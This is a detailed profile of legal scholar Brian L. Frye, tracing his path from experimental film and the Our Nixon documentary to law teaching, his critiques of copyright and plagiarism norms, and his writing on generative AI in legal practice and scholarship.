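# Brian L. Frye: his career in film and law, and his path to writing on generative AI

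## Who is Brian L. Frye, and how did he get from experimental film to teaching law?

Brian L. Frye is an American legal scholar and filmmaker who came to law fairly late, after working in experimental film. He has been Professor of Law at Tulane University in New Orleans since July 2026, after fourteen years at the University of Kentucky. He specializes in intellectual property, which covers copyright, patents and trademarks, and is most interested in how it affects art and artists. He is known largely for arguing that the rules against plagiarism are mostly unjustified and for using law review articles as a medium for conceptual art. He has also written on NFTs (blockchain tokens that people trade as art) and, more recently, on generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images from a prompt).

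### Film school and the Whitney Biennial

Frye studied cinema at the University of California, Berkeley, and then earned a Master of Fine Arts in filmmaking from the San Francisco Art Institute in May 1997. Sources date his Berkeley degree to either 1994 or 1995. His June 2026 CV lists December 1994, an author's note he published in 2008 gives 1995, and his University of Kentucky profile has 1995 in its text and 1994 in the list below it. December 1994 is the most exact date, and the 1995 date probably arose because a degree finished that month belongs to the 1994–95 academic year.

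Frye's CV lists him as a filmmaker from 1995 and a critic from 2000. He made short films and videos, many of them from found footage, which is film shot by other people for other purposes. The New York Film Festival, the Museum of Modern Art and the Pompidou Center all showed his work. In 2002 the Whitney Museum in New York included him in its Biennial, a large survey of contemporary American art, and it also has his work in its permanent collection. He wrote criticism for *The New Republic*, *Film Comment*, *Cineaste* and *October*, among others. He also worked for the Film-Makers' Cooperative, a New York distributor of experimental film, and sat on its board. Two decades later, in 2023, he defended its parent organisation, the New American Cinema Group, as a lawyer in a federal lawsuit.

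### Law school, clerkships and a law firm

He started law school in 2002, the year of the Biennial. According to some accounts, he enrolled at Georgetown, but his CV lists only New York University, where he earned his law degree, cum laude, in May 2005. Both could be correct if he transferred, since transfer students receive their degree from the second school.

Frye then spent two years as a law clerk, a job that involves helping a judge with research and drafting and is a common first step towards teaching law. He clerked for Justice Richard B. Sanders of the Washington Supreme Court from June 2005 to June 2006, then for Judge Andrew J. Kleinfeld of the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit until June 2007. From October 2007 to January 2010 he was a litigation associate at Sullivan & Cromwell, a corporate law firm in New York. While there, as a junior lawyer with no academic post, he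 published the article that first made his name.

### The story of *United States v. Miller*

The article began as research for Burt Neuborne, a civil liberties professor at NYU. Neuborne's project led Frye to *United States v. Miller*, a 1939 case that was then the only Supreme Court decision interpreting the Second Amendment, which protects the right to keep and bear arms. Supporters and opponents of gun control both claimed the case supported them. Frye told NYU Law's *Supreme Citing* that hardly anyone had gone to the archives to learn what had happened in the case, so he did it himself in his spare time during his clerkships. The article appeared in the *NYU Journal of Law & Liberty*, which he had helped found.

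A good part of *The Peculiar Story of United States v. Miller* (2008) reads like crime reporting. Jack Miller was a small-time Oklahoma criminal who had worked as lookout and driver for the O'Malleys, a gang of bank robbers, then testified against them in exchange for immunity. In April 1938, state police stopped Miller and Frank Layton in Arkansas with an unregistered sawed-off shotgun in the car. Prosecutors charged them under the National Firearms Act of 1934. The Act put a $200 tax on each transfer of such a weapon, when an ordinary shotgun cost about $30 new, and made it a crime to take an unregistered one across state lines. Frye sees the Act as a ban drafted as a tax so that it would survive in court.

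Miller and Layton pleaded guilty, but the trial judge, Heartsill Ragon, refused their pleas, appointed a lawyer for them, and then dismissed the charges, holding that the Act violated the Second Amendment. His opinion gave no facts and no real argument. Yet as a congressman, Ragon had wanted pistols banned and had rejected Second Amendment objections to federal gun control. Frye concluded that Ragon did not believe his own ruling and had probably colluded with the government to create an ideal test case, which it could appeal against a defendant who would give no trouble.

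The government appealed directly to the Supreme Court. Miller's lawyer, Paul Gutensohn, was working unpaid. Two days before the hearing, he telegraphed that he could get no money from his clients and suggested that the Court decide the case on the government's brief. The justices therefore heard only the government's side on 30 March 1939. Miller was shot dead a few days later, and in May the Court reversed Ragon's ruling by eight votes to none.

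Frye read that decision narrowly. The Court held that the Second Amendment did not protect a short-barrelled shotgun, because nothing showed that such a gun was useful to a militia. He argued that in practice this meant only that Congress may tax the firearms that criminals use. The opinion's broader remarks about who may own which weapons were dicta, statements that are unnecessary to a court's decision and do not bind later courts. He called the case "coherent, but largely irrelevant" to the modern argument over gun rights.

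Frye has much better evidence for the one-sided appeal than for the collusion. Letters, telegrams and court files document the appeal. He infers the collusion from Ragon's record in Congress, the thinness of Ragon's opinion, and the fact that Ragon had met Miller's kind of witness before, when he presided over an O'Malley prosecution. The inference is plausible, and Frye qualified it with "probably".

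The Supreme Court used the well-documented part of Frye's article in *District of Columbia v. Heller*. In that June 2008 decision, it struck down Washington's handgun ban by five votes to four and held that the Second Amendment protects an individual's right to own a gun. Justice John Paul Stevens relied heavily on *Miller* in his dissent. Justice Antonin Scalia replied for the majority that *Miller* had never been a thorough examination of the amendment. He pointed out that nobody had filed a brief or argued for the defendants, citing Frye's account of the appeal. The majority did not adopt the theory about Ragon, and it still took from *Miller* the rule that the amendment does not protect weapons that law-abiding citizens do not typically own for lawful purposes. Frye's article did not shape the ruling, but it supplied a fact that made a precedent easier to discount, which was remarkable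 for an associate at a law firm.

After the 2008 article came out, Miller's family contacted Frye, and he discussed their account in July 2026 on The Weekly Reload Podcast's *Confronting the Flawed Story Behind the First SCOTUS Second Amendment Case* (2026). Frye had based his portrait of Miller on police and newspaper accounts, which Miller's great-granddaughter disputes. She says Miller was persecuted and that others forced him into at least some of the crimes. Frye now says that local police singled Miller out for his Cherokee background and took part in the bank robberies themselves. He acknowledges that the family has its own reasons for telling the story this way, but he finds her credible and is writing a new paper. If she is right, the half of the article about Miller as a gangster needs rewriting, but the half that Scalia cited would stand because it comes from court records.

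### Hofstra, Kentucky and Tulane

In January 2010 Frye left the firm for a visiting post at Hofstra University on Long Island, then took a permanent job at Kentucky. "Spears-Gilbert" in his later titles is the name of an endowed professorship.

| Dates | Law school | Post |
|---|---|---|
| January 2010 – June 2012 | Hofstra | Visiting Assistant Professor |
| July 2012 – June 2016 | Kentucky | Assistant Professor |
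| July 2016 – June 2020 | Kentucky | Spears-Gilbert Associate Professor |
| May – June, 2017 and 2018 | Jilin University, China | Visiting Professor |
| July 2020 – June 2026 | Kentucky | Spears-Gilbert Professor |
| January – April 2021; August – December 2022 | Southern University, Baton Rouge | Visiting Professor |
| January 2023 – May 2024 | Tulane | Visiting Professor |
| July 2026 – present | Tulane | Professor of Law |

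These dates come from his CV. Tulane Law School's *Tulane Law Welcomes Professor Brian Frye to the Faculty* also lists undated visits to Boston University and Florida State, which are not on the CV. At Kentucky he taught civil procedure, copyright, trademark and the law of nonprofit organisations, and directed the intellectual property programme. At Tulane he teaches intellectual property, the legal profession and a seminar on art law. Many older online biographies still list him at Kentucky.

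### *Our Nixon*

Frye stayed involved with film after he began his legal career. In the summer of 2006, between clerkships, he published an essay in *Cineaste* about three "great filmmakers", H.R. Haldeman, John Ehrlichman and Dwight Chapin. All three had worked for President Richard Nixon, Haldeman as chief of staff, Ehrlichman as domestic affairs adviser and Chapin as a special assistant. Between 1969 and 1973, they filmed around the White House and on foreign trips with Super 8 home-movie cameras. Their footage became the feature documentary *Our Nixon* (2013).

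Investigators had confiscated the reels during the Watergate inquiry. The films were silent and often badly shot, and as Film Comment's *Our Nixon Outtakes* explains, they contained little that could incriminate anyone, so they sat in the National Archives for decades and almost everybody forgot about them. Film Comment and the broadcaster's publicity give the total as over 500 reels, while Moving Image Archive News' *Our Nixon is Probably Not Your Nixon* gives it as 450, running to some 26 hours. One shot shows Pope Paul VI sideways because Haldeman had smuggled the camera into the Vatican. The footage was in the public domain, so anyone could use it, but copying it cost money. A Kickstarter campaign helped to pay for the transfers, according to an account on the History News Network.

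Penny Lane directed *Our Nixon*, and she and Frye produced it together and selected the footage. The film is made up entirely of the home movies and other archival recordings of the period. SXSW's listing accurately credits Haldeman, Ehrlichman and Chapin, who shot the home movies, as the cinematographers.

*Our Nixon* premiered at the Rotterdam festival and later screened at SXSW, the festival in Austin, Texas, as What Not to Doc's *On Cable* (July 2013) records. Tulane Law School's *Brian L. Frye* puts the premiere at SXSW, but the Los Angeles Times' *CNN Films acquires SXSW doc ‘Our Nixon’ to air on the network* calls that screening the film's North American debut. CNN broadcast the film on 1 August 2013, and the distributor Cinedigm opened it in cinemas at the end of the month. By then Frye had been an assistant professor for a year.

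### Podcast and readership

In 2018 Frye started *Ipse Dixit*, a podcast in which he interviews legal scholars about their work. The title is Latin for "he himself said it", a phrase lawyers use for a claim supported only by the speaker's word. According to his CV, he has interviewed more than 700 scholars, while Tulane lists more than 800 episodes. Both figures may be right, since a scholar can appear more than once. This is an unusual amount of time for an academic to spend on other people's articles, and the podcast has made him a familiar voice to law professors who do not work on copyright.

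Frye's papers are also downloaded often from SSRN, a website where scholars post papers for anyone to read free of charge, usually before a journal publishes them. According to UK Rosenberg College of Law's *UK Rosenberg Law Professor Brian Frye Among SSRN's Most Downloaded Authors*, on 1 March 2025 he ranked 26th among 3,000 law authors for new downloads over the previous twelve months, with 12,148. Frye took the figure to mean that many people read his work and that it has some effect in the world. Many people probably do read it, but a download count doesn't show that it has an effect. The total is also partly due to how much he has written. He had posted more than 100 articles, so they averaged at most about 120 downloads each over the year.

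### Copyright and plagiarism

Much of what is in those articles depends on the difference between copyright infringement and plagiarism, which people often blur. Copyright is a legal right to control the copying of original expression. It does not cover ideas or facts, and it eventually expires. Plagiarism norms are the rules by which schools, universities and professions forbid using someone else's words or ideas without credit. If a student hands in an ode by Keats as her own, she has plagiarised, and her college may well expel her. Nobody can sue her for copyright infringement, though, because Keats died in 1821 and the poem is in the public domain. If she instead posts the whole of a novel published this year online without permission, with the author's name on every page, she has not plagiarised. The publisher can still sue her for copyright infringement, because crediting the author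 is no substitute for permission.

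## What does he argue about copyright, plagiarism, charities and art?

Frye applies the same test to copyright and plagiarism norms. A right over expression or ideas is justified only if it leads people to produce works they would not otherwise have produced, and the public gains more from those works than it loses from the restrictions. An author's hard work or feeling of ownership does not justify such a right. He states this most bluntly in *Aspirational Attribution* (2026), where he calls himself "a zealous consequentialist", but he was already using the test ten years earlier.

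### The incentive test

A novel takes a long time to write and costs almost nothing to copy. If anyone may sell copies, the price falls towards the cost of copying and the novelist cannot recover the cost of writing. Some people will foresee this and not write. Copyright lets authors charge more for a while, so Frye describes it as a subsidy that readers pay. The argument depends on the marginal author, who would produce a work for a given reward but not without it.

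Suppose ten people each have a book in mind. Six will write theirs for free, because they enjoy writing or want a reputation. Three will write only if they can expect to earn $20,000, which copyright makes possible. The tenth wants $100,000 and will not write either way. The public gets six books without copyright and nine with it. Say each extra book is worth $50,000 to the public, and copyright costs the public $10,000 per book in higher prices and refused permissions. The three extra books are worth $150,000 to the public. The restrictions cost it $90,000, because they apply to all nine books, including the six that would have been written anyway. The public comes out $60,000 ahead.

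Suppose Congress makes copyright last longer, and the cost doubles to $20,000 a book. If the tenth author still won't write, the public pays another $90,000 for the same nine books. The gain of $60,000 becomes a loss of $30,000, so the extension fails Frye's test.

In *Copyright as Charity* (2015), Frye complains that actual copyright law does not attempt this calculation. An email gets the same protection as a feature film, though nobody sends emails to get the copyright. He concedes that the law could not practically set a different term for every author and work. But he points out that it does not even distinguish between kinds of work with obviously different costs, and that Congress never seriously considered marginal authors when it set the term.

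The test is hard to apply because nobody has the real numbers, so the outcome depends heavily on who has to produce them. Frye puts that burden on whoever defends the right. A defender could reply that abolishing a long-standing rule is also risky.

### Machiavelli and moral rights

Frye applies a consequentialist test, judging intellectual property by its outcomes. Under deontological theories, creators are owed such rights whatever the outcomes. In one version, which goes back to John Locke, people own what their labour produces. In another, which draws on Kant and Hegel, authors are entitled to control their works because those works express their personalities.

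In *Faith-Based Intellectual Property* (2015), the Stanford law professor Mark Lemley argued that scholars were retreating to moral theories of this kind because the evidence did not fully support intellectual property rights in their current form. Frye replied in *Machiavellian Intellectual Property* (2016). He agreed that consequentialist and deontological theories start from incompatible premises, since a consequentialist must reject a right that reduces social welfare and a deontologist need not. But he drew on Isaiah Berlin's reading of Machiavelli to argue that people can hold different moral theories in different contexts, and proposed a consequentialist public theory alongside deontological private ones. On this view, a legislator deciding how long copyright should last would consider only the effects, while a novelist could still believe that her book is hers by right.

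This is a neat compromise, but it is harder to apply to plagiarism. No legislature wrote the plagiarism norms. Scholars enforce them on one another because they believe people deserve credit, which looks like the sort of private theory Frye is willing to tolerate. Yet he judges the norms by the public test. The best defence of this is probably that a university exercises power over a student when it expels them, so it needs a better reason than its own convictions.

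### What charities have to do with copyright

Frye thinks nonprofit law and copyright deal with the same problem, which is that markets undersupply public goods. Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can be kept from using it. Street lighting is an example, and so are ideas and expressions if no intellectual property law restricts them. Markets undersupply these goods because people can free ride, or enjoy them without paying.

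Governments can fund public goods through taxes, but Frye (2014) explains in *Solving Charity Failures* that this only partly works because elected governments tend to supply what the median voter wants. If a minority wants much more of something, such as homeless shelters or experimental art, the government will supply less than they want. The minority can fund it through a charity, but charities also have free riders, who benefit without donating.

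According to the theory Frye adopts, the US tax deduction for charitable gifts helps to make up the difference. Someone who pays tax at 25% and gives $100 to a charity saves $25 in tax, so the gift costs the donor $75 and the government in effect adds the other $25. The donor still chooses the charity. The deduction is meant to persuade marginal donors, who would give only with the subsidy.

The charitable tax deduction does little to subsidise gifts from people on low incomes. At the tax rates of the time, a $100 gift earned a subsidy of $39.60 for a donor in the top bracket and $10 for one in the lowest. Most low earners got nothing, because only people who itemised their deductions could claim it, and about 70% of taxpayers did not. Frye calls the resulting gaps "charity failures". He argues that crowdfunding fills some of them by offering small donors a reward instead of a tax break.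 His opening example is a campaign to put up a statue of RoboCop in Detroit. The mayor had said no, but 2,718 people pledged $67,436 on Kickstarter, which had also helped to fund *Our Nixon*.

Frye takes crowdfunding's success as support for the theory. By March 2014, Kickstarter had received over $1 billion in pledges, while the National Endowment for the Arts had a 2014 budget of $146 million. This comparison exaggerates Kickstarter's relative size because it sets nearly five years of pledges against one year's budget. The total also doesn't show why people gave. Some may have simply wanted the reward, and Frye acknowledges that the internet also made it much cheaper to ask large numbers of people for small sums.

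*Copyright as Charity* compares copyright, which subsidises marginal authors, with the charitable deduction, which subsidises marginal donors. Both can lead to more books and films. Frye thinks copyright is better at getting a work made, since authors usually know best whether a project is worth their time, and they earn nothing unless people want the result. But once the work exists, copyright makes it more expensive to use, and anyone who wants to reuse it has to find the owner and get permission. Donations don't create these obstacles. He concludes that copyright should give authors just enough to get them to start, and that any further support should come from charity, crowdfunding and similar arrangements.

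Frye reports critics' complaint that the charitable deduction mostly supports what rich people like, such as museums and universities. This raises a difficulty, because if donors took over part of copyright's role, their tastes would have more influence on what gets made. Crowdfunding would help only to the extent that small donors make up the difference.

### The case against plagiarism norms

*Plagiarism is Not a Crime* (2016) opens with eleven epigraphs, most of them the same joke (copying one author is plagiarism, copying several is research) credited to different people. The argument that follows has five steps:

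1. Plagiarism norms work like a property right in credit, so they need the same justification as copyright. They must leave the public better off.
2. Copyright already lets authors insist on credit for their original expression, because they can refuse permission to anyone who won't give it. Plagiarism norms add a right to credit for what copyright leaves free, such as facts, ideas, short phrases and very old books.
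3. This extra right does not lead marginal scholars to write more.
4. It does have costs.
5. The norms against copying that does not infringe copyright are therefore unjustified, and people should ignore them.

Frye acknowledges that his conclusions depend heavily on his premises. He tells readers who believe in moral rights that they will reject those premises and will not find his conclusions compelling.

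In the second step, he looks at what plagiarism norms cover. The Modern Language Association, whose definition many universities follow, requires credit for an "apt phrase" or a "line of thinking". Kentucky's rules forbade students to borrow "ideas, organization, wording or anything else" without acknowledgement. Frye went through those rules line by line and said they confused him. One sentence, read literally, banned copying even with credit. Another seemed to let students discuss their work with a tutor but not use the advice.

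The third step matters most. The legal scholar David Nimmer had argued that academics write entirely or largely for credit, because their articles earn them almost nothing. Frye answers that this is speculation, and that most authors outside universities keep writing even though they know anyone is free to use facts and ideas. In *Aspirational Attribution* he adds that legal scholars publish to get jobs, tenure, promotion and research money, and that most scholarship is never cited anyway. He calls most legal scholars "inframarginal" with respect to attribution, meaning that they would write without it, like the six authors in the example above.

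These other rewards are less separate from credit than he suggests. A tenure committee rewards a scholar for work it believes is hers. If colleagues could freely publish her ideas as their own, the committee would have more trouble telling whose ideas they were, and the prospect of tenure would give scholars less reason to develop new ones. Frye admits he has no evidence that the norms fail to increase scholarship, but he argues that they have existed for some 2,000 years, and if they worked, their defenders ought to be able to show it by now.

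He says that compulsory citations send readers to sources that don't help them, and reward scholars for being the first to express an idea when it may be more useful to express it well. He adds that an accusation of plagiarism can wreck a career even if the copying was trivial. He accepts that some of these harms are small, but on his test even a small harm is too much if the public gets nothing in return.

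### Who owns an idea?

In *Plagiarize This Paper* (2020), Frye considers whom plagiarism norms serve. He argues that academics care little about copyright because hardly anyone would pay for their articles. They want to own ideas, which copyright does not cover, so they made their own rule that anyone who uses an idea owes its author a citation. He calls this rent-seeking, the economist's term for getting income from a privilege instead of from producing something.

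He then argues that the right to credit is not the author's property. An owner can give property away, but if Frye announces that anyone may copy him without credit, other academics can still punish a person who does. He concludes that plagiarism norms are "cartel rules", which a profession imposes on its members and everyone else for its own benefit. Within the profession, they work as a tax on junior scholars, who cite their seniors generously in case one of them takes offence.

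Other trades have rules that suit their own interests. Comedians punish joke-stealing. Journalists, in practice, expect credit for copied words but not for copied ideas. Practising lawyers hardly care, as Megan Boyd and Frye explain in *Plagiarism Pedagogy* (2021). They reuse arguments and contracts that have already worked, and partners sign documents that junior lawyers wrote, because it saves clients money. This variety suggests that plagiarism is not a universal moral offence, but it is weaker evidence of a cartel, since readers' needs vary in the same way. The parties to a contract want it to hold up in court and have no reason to care who drafted it first, while a historian's readers often need to know where a claim came from.

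The philosopher Agnes Callard drew on Frye's work in two essays published in late 2019, *Is Plagiarism Wrong?* in *The Point* and *In Defense of Plagiarism, Sort Of* in *The Chronicle of Higher Education*. She argued that academics have mistaken a convention for a moral rule, and that they have a motive to do so because the law does not let them own their ideas. Her argument supports Frye's account of the problem but stops short of his solution, since a convention can be worth keeping even if breaking it is not a serious wrong.

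### Readers, students and junior scholars

Richard Posner, a federal judge and a leading figure in the economic analysis of law, defended the norms on grounds much closer to Frye's own. He argued that plagiarism is a kind of fraud, because a reader buys a book she believes is original when she would have bought the earlier book had she known about the copying. Frye calls this circular, arguing that readers assume uncredited work is original only because of plagiarism norms, so without the norms they would not be misled. He still wants authors to cite sources when it would help a reasonable reader, but to decide for themselves when that is.

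His reply is a good answer to a reader's general sense of having been cheated, but it is weaker when someone uses a text to judge its author. For example, an editor choosing whom to commission wants to know whether the applicant can write, and would want to know this even if there were no norms against plagiarism.

Frye has a separate answer for students. Most student essays have one reader, who soon forgets them, so rules that exist to inform the public make no sense there. He would have universities ban cheating instead, which he defines as practices that do not promote learning. A student who handed in Keats's ode as her own would still be in trouble, but not one who copied a passage and then cut words, changed the grammar and swapped in synonyms. The writing scholar Rebecca Moore Howard calls this "patch writing" and considers it a way of learning to write. The distinction is sensible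 and narrows his quarrel with teachers a good deal. But employers and other universities also use grades to judge what a student can do, and he says little about how grades would stay reliable.

Frye agrees with his opponents that plagiarism can do the most harm to junior scholars. In *Plagiarize This Paper* he describes senior academics who take ideas that juniors have shared in confidence and publish them first, after which the junior may have to abandon a whole project. He calls this "reprehensible" and compares it to the theft of a trade secret, where the wrong lies in the breach of trust. He thinks plagiarism norms do little to prevent it, since victims are afraid to accuse a mentor, and may even help the thief, because whoever publishes first counts as the owner. He would rather that juniors named the culprits publicly.

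Frye acknowledges that his evidence here is anecdotal. If juniors are too frightened to complain formally, they seem unlikely to accuse anyone publicly. Weak enforcement could equally be a reason to protect them better. His comparison with trade secrets suggests one possible protection, a rule against betraying confidences that would not require anyone to cite published ideas.

### Giving the credit away

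Frye has tried to apply the theory to his own work. *Plagiarize This Paper* takes its title from *Steal This Book* (1971), by the activist Abbie Hoffman. Hoffman's book carried an ordinary copyright notice, but Frye put his essay in the public domain and gave readers express permission to publish it under their own names. His author page on SSRN extends the same offer to all his articles. A reviewer for Jotwell, a site where law professors recommend new scholarship, accepted the offer and began a favourable review with a passage copied from the essay.

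In March 2020 he went further and bought an article. Frye (2020) recounts in *Illegitimacy of Plagiarism Norms* that shortly before midnight on a Thursday, "fortified by bourbon", he asked a writer at an essay mill, a company that sells ready-made student papers, to explain why plagiarism norms are illegitimate. He suggested a couple of arguments and told the writer to be creative. The reply came late on Sunday, and Frye posted the ten-page result under his own name. The abstract discloses all of this, so nobody was deceived. Since the writer also agreed to give up the credit, anyone who still objects has to explain who was wronged.

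Later that year, in *A Legal Scholarship Jubilee*, he offered to reattribute his articles to people who asked for one. Offers like these show that he is sincere, but not that other scholars would write without credit. As an established professor, he had little to lose. Giving away his articles also made him better known, a benefit that a junior scholar looking for a first job could not count on.

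### Law reviews as art

The bought article and the jubilee are also conceptual art, in which the idea is the work and the object matters little. Frye published the clearest example, *SEC No-Action Letter Request*, in the *Creighton Law Review* in 2021. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates investments in the United States. A business unsure whether a plan is legal can ask the agency's staff for a "no-action letter", in which they say they would not recommend proceedings against it. Frye's article is a request for one, covering the sale of his own conceptual artwork. It raises a real legal question, because a security is, roughly, an investment whose buyers expect to profit from someone else's efforts, and many people buy art hoping that the artist's career will raise its price.

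NFTs made that question urgent, because people were openly trading them for profit. They also fit his views on copyright. The buyer of an NFT owns only the token, and everyone else can keep copying the image. If collectors will pay for the token alone, some artists can earn a living without a right to stop copying, and fewer marginal authors need copyright.

In December 2022 Frye published a column called *NFTs Are Securities and It's Great*. By the summer of 2024, he and Jonathan Mann, a songwriter who sells his songs as NFTs, had sued the SEC in federal court in Louisiana. They asked for a declaration that the NFTs they planned to sell were not securities, so they could sell them without registration. Frye's next column, that August, was called *Art Is Not a Security*.

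## How did he come to write about generative AI, and why does he defend writing with it?

Frye's work on generative AI grew mostly out of his work on plagiarism. He already believed that people often need a useful text more than an original one, so a machine that could produce useful text did not alarm him. Five years before ChatGPT, he had also written about whether a machine could have a mind.

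### Lions, bats and thermostats

In October 2017 Saudi Arabia granted citizenship to Sophia, a humanoid robot. In *The Lion, the Bat & the Thermostat*, Frye (2017) dismissed the grant as symbolic but used it to ask whether a robot could ever have rights. He published the essay in the *Savannah Law Review* the following year.

In 1992, the legal scholar Lawrence Solum asked whether an artificial intelligence could serve as a trustee or claim constitutional rights. He predicted that if it could imitate a person well enough, nobody would much care whether it was conscious. Frye thought Solum was probably right about the courts, but he started from theories of mind and asked what each one implies about rights.

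Frye's answer to whether robots could have rights depends on the kind of right. The law already protects some objects, such as historic buildings, and could protect robots in the same way. It could also treat a robot like a company, which has legal rights because they are useful to people. The rights of a human being are different, because Frye regards people as ends in themselves. If minds are separate from bodies, as dualists believe, a robot would need something like a soul to qualify for these rights. If the brain is a kind of computer, the right program would be enough. Others hold that the question can't be answered yet, because nobody knows how brains produce consciousness. Frye seems closest to this last view. He points out that scientists had mapped all 302 neurons of a roundworm and still could not explain how its brain worked.

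The three metaphors in the title come from philosophers. Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote that if a lion could speak, we could not understand him, which Frye takes to mean that we do not share a lion's experience. Thomas Nagel argued that we can learn how a bat finds its way by echoes but not what it is like to be one. Daniel Dennett said a thermostat has beliefs, in the sense that we can predict what it will do by treating it as if it had them, and David Chalmers suggested that it might even have very simple experiences. Frye adds a warning against "compulsive anthropomorphism", the habit of imagining that animals and machines have minds like ours. He ends by suggesting that a computer might become conscious in a form so alien that we would not notice.

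The warning applies even more to chatbots than to the computers of 2017, because chatbots produce text that sounds like a person. But Frye also says there is "every reason to assume" that human brains are not universal Turing machines, the idealised general-purpose computers of mathematical theory. That goes further than his argument allows, because we can't rule out that brains are such machines if nobody knows how they work.

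### Interviewing ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Three days later, in *Should Using an AI Text Generator to Produce Academic Writing Be Plagiarism?*, Frye (2022) answered the title question with "Who knows" and suggested asking the AI. He typed in a series of questions and copied out the responses. In his foreword to the published version, Frye (2023) adds that he did this "while taking a bath with a bottle of champagne" and left out citations because they would "obviously be superfluous".

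The *Fordham Intellectual Property, Media & Entertainment Law Journal* published the exchange in 2023, with Frye's questions in bold and ChatGPT's answers in italics. The journal's recommended citation lists "Brian L. Frye and Chat GPT" as the authors.

The student editors were unsure what to do about footnotes. Law reviews normally require one for almost every claim, so that readers can check it. But according to the editors' summary, ChatGPT's output described it as using essentially everything as a source, and they wondered how anyone could cite that. They added footnotes anyway, though far fewer than usual. Many cite Frye's own articles on similar subjects and do not support the sentences they are attached to. There are fewer notes in the second half, where ChatGPT had begun to reuse its earlier answers. The editors admitted that they still disagreed about how to edit such a text.

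Their problem also affects plagiarism norms, which are based on the assumption that there is a source to name. If a sentence draws a little on millions of texts, there is nobody in particular to credit. However, ChatGPT's description of itself is poor evidence that this is what happens, because a chatbot produces likely text, and likely text about chatbots can be wrong. Some of its answers may also repeat an idea that came from one identifiable person.

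It would be a mistake to quote the answers in italics as Frye's opinion of plagiarism, because he copied them without endorsing them, and a differently worded question might have produced a different reply. The mistake is easy to make because the recommended citation puts his name first.

Frye gives his own opinion in the abstract, concluding that "we have little to worry about". He argues that if students can answer a teacher's questions satisfactorily with an AI text generator, the questions are superficial, and that a scholar whose work an AI can compete with is a superficial thinker. This was a fair criticism of some exams in 2022, but it is much less convincing now that AI systems do well on questions that are clearly not superficial. Beginners also need practice on easy questions, even if a machine can answer them well.

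Frye had used the same method in 2020, when he had an essay-mill writer produce an article and then disclosed it. Unlike that writer, the people whose writing OpenAI used to train ChatGPT had not agreed to give up credit. Frye returned to AI-written scholarship in *Apologia Pro Plagio Suo* (2024), which deals mainly with copyright.

### Teaching lawyers to copy, then to prompt

Frye's most practical defence of writing with AI comes from his work with Megan Boyd, who teaches law at Georgia State University. In *Plagiarism Pedagogy*, they argued that because practising lawyers habitually copy, law schools should teach students to copy well. They said that a lawyer who does not plagiarise is "committing malpractice", but that one who does may not bill the client as if she had written the document from scratch.

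In *The Duty of Efficiency & Generative AI Pedagogy*, Boyd and Frye (2025) extend this to AI. They start from two duties that lawyers owe their clients. The duty of care requires competent work, and the duty of loyalty requires lawyers to put the client's interests first. A lawyer who bills by the hour can always find more work and justify it as care. Boyd and Frye argue that the two duties together forbid this and require lawyers to do competent work as efficiently as possible. On this view, lawyers should use AI if it makes the work cheaper without making it worse.

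They concede that this "duty of efficiency" is "merely aspirational". It is hard to imagine anyone disciplining a lawyer over a reasonable judgement about how much work a case needed. They hope the duty will work as a social norm, since no lawyer wants a reputation for padding bills. Frye has long attacked another professional norm, but this one benefits clients, so it has a better chance of passing his test.

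The duty has limits. Lawyers must check whatever the AI produces, bill only for the time they spend, and keep confidential information out of any tool that does not guarantee to protect it. Boyd and Frye describe several cases in which people did not check the AI's output. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers filed a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had made up, then defended it for months before admitting where the decisions came from. The court fined them $5,000. In a Missouri appeal, a man representing himself cited 24 cases, 22 of which were partly or wholly fictitious, and the court ordered him to pay $10,000 towards the other side's legal fees.

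Some courts responded by restricting AI or requiring lawyers to disclose it. Boyd and Frye think this misses the problem, which is that people file documents they have not read. Bad lawyers did that long before AI, and existing rules already punish it. They point out that no judge would require lawyers to disclose that they had used a form document. The comparison is a little too generous to AI, because a form can be out of date but does not invent new cases each time someone uses it.

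They draw this distinction themselves elsewhere in the article. They still recommend plagiarism for a familiar problem, because AI may change the words that made the original document effective. They think AI is more useful for an unfamiliar problem, where there may be nothing suitable to copy. It might even suggest an argument the lawyer would not have thought of.

They say law schools have, or at least should have, a similar duty to their students, who pay for an education whose quality they cannot easily judge. They argue that schools should therefore teach AI tools instead of banning them. In one proposed exercise, students put the same legal question to several AI systems and assess the answers. In another, they work out which facts they may ethically put into a prompt, ask an AI system whether a defendant should file a particular motion, and then make the decision themselves.

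Boyd and Frye tried something like the first exercise, asking three systems what someone must prove in a California "slip and fall" case, in which a person is injured on someone else's property. ChatGPT gave a reasonable outline with no citations. Lexis+ AI gave a similar one, but cited trial-court decisions that carry little or no weight as precedent. Westlaw's tool listed the elements of the wrong claim, trespass, including that the plaintiff owned the property and the defendant entered it. Boyd and Frye do not mention this error, but say the result was "much the same" as the others and, in a footnote, call the responses "decent".

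If two law professors can miss a mistake like that in an article about checking AI's work, a busy junior lawyer can too. This matters to their argument because AI is efficient only if it saves more time than the checking takes, and they report no figures on that. Their case is still strong for tasks where a lawyer can quickly check the result, such as summarising a document she knows well.

They also cite the ChatGPT article as proof that AI can produce legal scholarship "so long as you use it thoughtfully". They compare AI to an angle grinder, which saves time but is dangerous to anyone not paying attention.

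### The dispute with Lemley and Ouellette

Scholarship is a harder case than legal practice, because its readers often care where an idea came from. Mark Lemley and his Stanford colleague Lisa Larrimore Ouellette took up the question in *Plagiarism, Copyright, and AI* in October 2025. Frye, who in 2016 had answered Lemley's attack on moral theories of intellectual property, commented on a draft.

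Critics often call generative AI a "plagiarism machine". Lemley and Ouellette reply that this may be true, but not in the sense the critics mean. AI systems rarely copy enough of anyone's expression to infringe copyright, but their ideas do come from sources they are bad at identifying.

In *Plagiarism, Copyright, and AI*, Lemley and Ouellette separate three kinds of harm. Copyright infringement weakens the economic incentive to create new works. Plagiarism is a failure to be honest about where a work's material came from. Bad scholarly practice includes failing to verify claims or to read the relevant literature. A piece of writing can involve one of these without the others, so they want a separate response to each. They would leave plagiarism to academic norms and sanctions rather than expand copyright to cover it, because intellectual property law is not meant to punish every kind of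 free-riding.

Lemley and Ouellette also argue that disclosing the use of AI is not enough. Suppose a student asks a chatbot why a court changed its mind, and the answer repeats an explanation that one historian published in 1987. If the student discloses only that she used AI, her readers don't learn about the historian, and he gets no credit. As Frye reads them, Lemley and Ouellette would require her to find the historian and cite him. A simple disclosure rule also treats a student who had AI correct her commas like one who had it write most of her paper.

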